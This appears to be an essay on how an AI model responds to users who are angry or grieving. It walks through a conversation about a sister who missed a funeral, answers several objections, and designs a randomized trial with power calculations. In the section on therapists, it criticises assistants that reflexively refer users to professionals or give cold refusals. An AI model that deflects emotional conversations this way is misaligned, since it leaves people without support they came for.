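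In their third message, the user says that the chair was for their sister and that they had arranged everything alone, down to the sandwiches. Then they ask, "She's just selfish, isn't she?" The assistant answers, "You did all of that by yourself, on one of the worst days of your life. I can see why 'too busy at work' made you furious. I've only heard your side, so I can't tell you what kind of person she is. But if it was an ordinary week at work, she let you down badly."

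This turn follows the norm of validating without endorsing, which conflicts with acknowledging the feeling. An angry person may hear "I've only heard your side" as doubt. The assistant can reduce that risk by describing the user's experience in detail and keeping its reservation to one sentence. It also shouldn't avoid endorsement so strictly that it treats missing a parent's funeral as a matter of taste.

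The user now writes that they are about to tell their sister she's dead to them. The assistant replies, "Before you send anything, could you write down here the one thing you most want her to know? Then you could leave the phone in another room tonight. If you still want to send your message in the morning, you can." The assistant tries to calm the user first because they may act rashly. This conflicts with supporting a difficult conversation, since a calmer user might never have one. Writing down the complaint is meant to preserve it after the anger fades.

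The next morning, the user hasn't sent the message. They had written, "I want her to know I did it on my own," but now they wonder whether their sister would care. In the fifth turn, the assistant asks, "Do you think she knows how alone you were that day? Or do you think she knew, and stayed away anyway?" This offers reframing as a question, raising the possibility that the sister doesn't understand what she did while leaving room for the user's harsher view. Asking this in the opening reply would have presented the sister's side before the user had said why her absence hurt.

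The user decides that she probably doesn't know, and asks for help writing her a text. They keep rewriting it over the following evenings, and when they paste in the ninth version, the assistant replies, "I think the fourth one was ready. In it, you said you were hurt, had needed her, and would like to talk before the holiday. I can't find wording that guarantees a kind answer. Do you want to send it, or ring someone who knows you both first?"

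Supporting the conversation would mean helping with the draft once more, but the norm on repeated retelling is a reason to stop. At this point the repetition matters more, because more editing is helping the user avoid their sister. The assistant still leaves the decision to the user. Sending nothing would also be a reasonable end to the conversation if they chose it and weren't simply afraid.

### An assistant is not a therapist

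Critics could object that these norms ask a chatbot to do a therapist's job. A general assistant has no clinical training, can't see the user's face and may not know whether they are ill. On this view it should be kind, decline to go further and recommend a professional.

Most of the norms describe what a sensible friend does, but recommending professional help can easily become a way of ending the conversation. OpenAI lists a reply that begins "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one" as a violation, even when the user mentions suicide. Anthropic warns against training a model to always recommend professional help on emotional topics, because the model might learn that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to.

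The objection is more persuasive for some replies than others. An assistant that tells a user they are ruminating, or have prolonged grief disorder, is close to making a diagnosis. It can instead describe what it has observed, such as the ninth draft, and ask what the user makes of it. It also shouldn't start exposure therapy or any other treatment on its own initiative. Liu and colleagues rank unrequested diagnosis and therapy among the most serious faults, but they also give their lowest safety score to a cold, bureaucratic refusal.

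### Some people only want comfort

A user who has had a terrible day may not want to explore their feelings. Questions can be tiring, and it would be patronising to withhold comfort because it might not lead to recovery. If a user says they only want company, the assistant should believe them and stop asking questions.

A user's wishes on a given evening can still differ from what they would want over a month. In Barkhuff's study, many of the people who kept asking a chatbot for reassurance also wanted to stop. An assistant can respect both wishes by giving comfort when a user asks for it and mentioning the pattern if it continues. Anthropic recommends something similar for people who rely on Claude, though it doesn't specify when Claude should bring up other sources of support.

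### Norms that differ between cultures

Speaking openly about anger isn't equally acceptable in every family. In some, a younger sibling who confronted an older one would cause more hurt than the original offence, and relatives might instead settle the matter through an aunt. Research has also found that the effects of suppressing feelings depend partly on people's cultural values. Telling everyone to state their grievances directly could therefore do harm.

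*CompanionBench* ranked the models very similarly in English and Chinese (a correlation of 0.951). But Liu and colleagues used the same theories to define good support in both languages, and many of those theories come from European and American psychotherapy. The similar rankings show that models which satisfy these theories in English also tend to do so in Chinese, but not that good support is much the same everywhere or that Chinese users would choose the same replies.

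The assistant could ask, "How does your family usually deal with something like this?" Asking is more reliable than guessing from the user's language, since families that speak the same language differ too. Some norms probably need little adjustment. For example, an assistant would be unwise to call an absent person selfish in any culture. But "support difficult conversations" could mean helping the user decide what to ask the aunt to say.

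Cultural differences are one reason to treat the norms as defaults. Anthropic generally prefers broad principles to specific rules because a model may apply a rule badly in an unforeseen situation, though its researchers acknowledge that rules make behaviour easier to predict and test. A firm rule would suit the norm on danger best and the norm on the number of retellings least.

### A trial that follows people home

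To find out whether soothing replies lead people to suppress their feelings, researchers would have to vary the replies and observe what people do over the following days. A suitable trial would recruit adults with an unresolved grievance against someone they still see or hear from. It would exclude anyone afraid of that person or at risk of suicide, because the trial could endanger them.

Before the first conversation, participants would write down what happened and what they want from the other person. They would also supply a reminder, such as a message or a photograph, and rate how upset they feel when they look at it. The researchers would then randomly assign them to one of three versions of the same model or to a fourth group with no conversations.

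| Version | What its replies do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soothing | Comfort, reassure and suggest calming exercises | "You don't have to settle this tonight." |
| Endorsing | Agree with the user about causes and blame | "She put her job before her family." |
| Exploring | Ask what the feeling is about and offer other views as questions | "What hurts most about her not being there?" |

All three versions would begin with a similar validating sentence, so that none seems dismissive. People in these three groups would each have three 15-minute conversations over five days. Trained raters would check a sample of the replies to make sure that the versions differed, because a model told only to soothe could easily start agreeing with people about who is to blame.

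The outcomes would include relief, but the most important ones would come later.

| Outcome | Measurement | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Relief | Rating of mood | Just before and after each conversation |
| Suppression | Daily questions about whether they felt the emotion, hid it from others or tried not to think about the event | Each day for a week after the last conversation |
| Reactivity to reminders | Rating of how upset they feel on seeing their reminder again | One week and three months after the last conversation |
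| Action on the grievance | Whether they raised it, with whom and what they said | One week and three months after the last conversation |

Suppression is the hardest of these to measure. Someone who reports hiding no anger may have expressed it, or may no longer be angry. Comparing only people who were still angry would lose the benefit of random assignment, because the replies may have affected who stayed angry. The researchers could instead count the days on which each participant felt the emotion and hid it. They should also ask about rumination, since a chatbot that encourages people to explore their feelings could reduce suppression by keeping them preoccupied with the event.

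Raters who don't know which chatbot a participant used could judge whether a message to the sister stated the complaint and whether it insulted her. If a participant did nothing, the researchers would ask whether that person had decided to let the matter go or had put it off.

If the worry about soothing replies is right, people in the soothing group should feel at least as much relief after each conversation as those in the exploring group, but hide their feelings on more days, be more upset by the reminder a week later and raise the grievance less often. If they were calmer at the reminder and just as likely to raise the grievance, the worry would be wrong for conversations like these. If they were calmer but less likely to raise it, comfort would have helped with the feeling but left the problem with the other person unresolved.

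The endorsing group raises an ethical problem, because earlier experiments suggest that agreement can make people less willing to repair a relationship. Participants should know before they join that some versions may give one-sided replies. After the one-week measurements, the researchers should tell each person which version they used and remind them that its replies were based only on their account. This would weaken the three-month comparison, but waiting until after it to tell them would be hard to justify.

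The fourth group would answer the later questions on the same days as the others, so the researchers could tell whether any of the replies was better than no conversation.

### How many people the trial would need

The effect is probably small. Expressive writing, which takes similarly little time, has an average effect of about *d* = 0.15. To plan for a difference of that size between the soothing and exploring groups, suppose each group has *n* people and the outcome has a standard deviation of 1.

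1. Chance alone makes the difference between two group averages vary with a standard error of √(2/*n*).
2. In a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as significant.
3. For an 80% chance of reaching that threshold, known as 80% power, the true difference must lie a further 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all.
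4. So *d* = 2.80 × √(2/*n*), which gives *n* = 2 × 2.80² / *d*².
5. With *d* = 0.15, *n* = 15.68 / 0.0225, or about 700 people in each group.

Because the formula divides by the square of *d*, halving the effect quadruples the number of people required.

| Effect to detect (*d*) | Where an effect of about this size has appeared | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Reframing by a friend, two days after an upsetting film | 44 |
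| 0.20 | Adding validation to a chatbot's reappraisal of workplace anger | 393 |
| 0.15 | Expressive writing, averaged over 146 studies | about 700 |

Hu and colleagues compared a chatbot with a supposed human in an experiment with about 140 people per group. An experiment of that size would detect an effect of 0.15 only about one time in four.

Four groups of 700, including the one without conversations, make 2,800 people. If a fifth dropped out before the one-week measurement, the researchers would have to start with 3,500. They should also choose one main comparison in advance, preferably between how upset the soothing and exploring groups are by their reminders after a week. Treating all three comparisons between chatbot versions as equally important would require a stricter significance threshold and about 930 people per group before allowing for dropouts.

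Adjusting for the ratings people gave before the first conversation could reduce the number of participants needed. If people's first reaction to the reminder had a correlation of 0.5 with their later one, the adjustment would remove a quarter of the variation, and about 525 people per group would be enough.

A trial of this size would also be informative if it found no difference. With 700 people per group at follow-up, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.10 on either side of the estimate, so an estimate near zero would rule out an average harm as large as 0.15 from a few conversations. It wouldn't rule out harm to a minority, such as people who brood. Detecting a difference of 0.15 between the effects on brooders and on everyone else would take about four times as many participants, even if half of them were brooders.

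Three conversations are also too few to show whether people make a habit of going to the chatbot for comfort. After the one-week measurements, the researchers could let participants keep using the chatbot and record how often they came back and whether they did so instead of answering the other person.

If the exploring version did best, the result wouldn't show which of its norms had helped. A further experiment could test three untested details at once by randomly varying whether validation comes before or after reframing, whether the reframing is a question or a statement, and whether the assistant asks what the user wants. This would create eight versions of the chatbot, but every participant would count towards all three comparisons, so 1,400 people would give each comparison 700 on either side. The design assumes that the effect of one detail doesn't depend much on the others.
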